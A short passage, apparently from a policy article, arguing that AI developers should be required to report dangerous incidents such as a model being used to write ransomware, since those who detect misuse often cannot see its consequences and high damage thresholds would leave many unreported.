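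They also argue that reporting should be mandatory, because the people who detect a dangerous event often cannot see its consequences. A developer may notice that someone used its model to write ransomware but never learn which hospital the attackers hit. The hospital will know that patients suffered but may not know that the attackers used AI. If developers have to report only after confirming 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, many will never know that they should.
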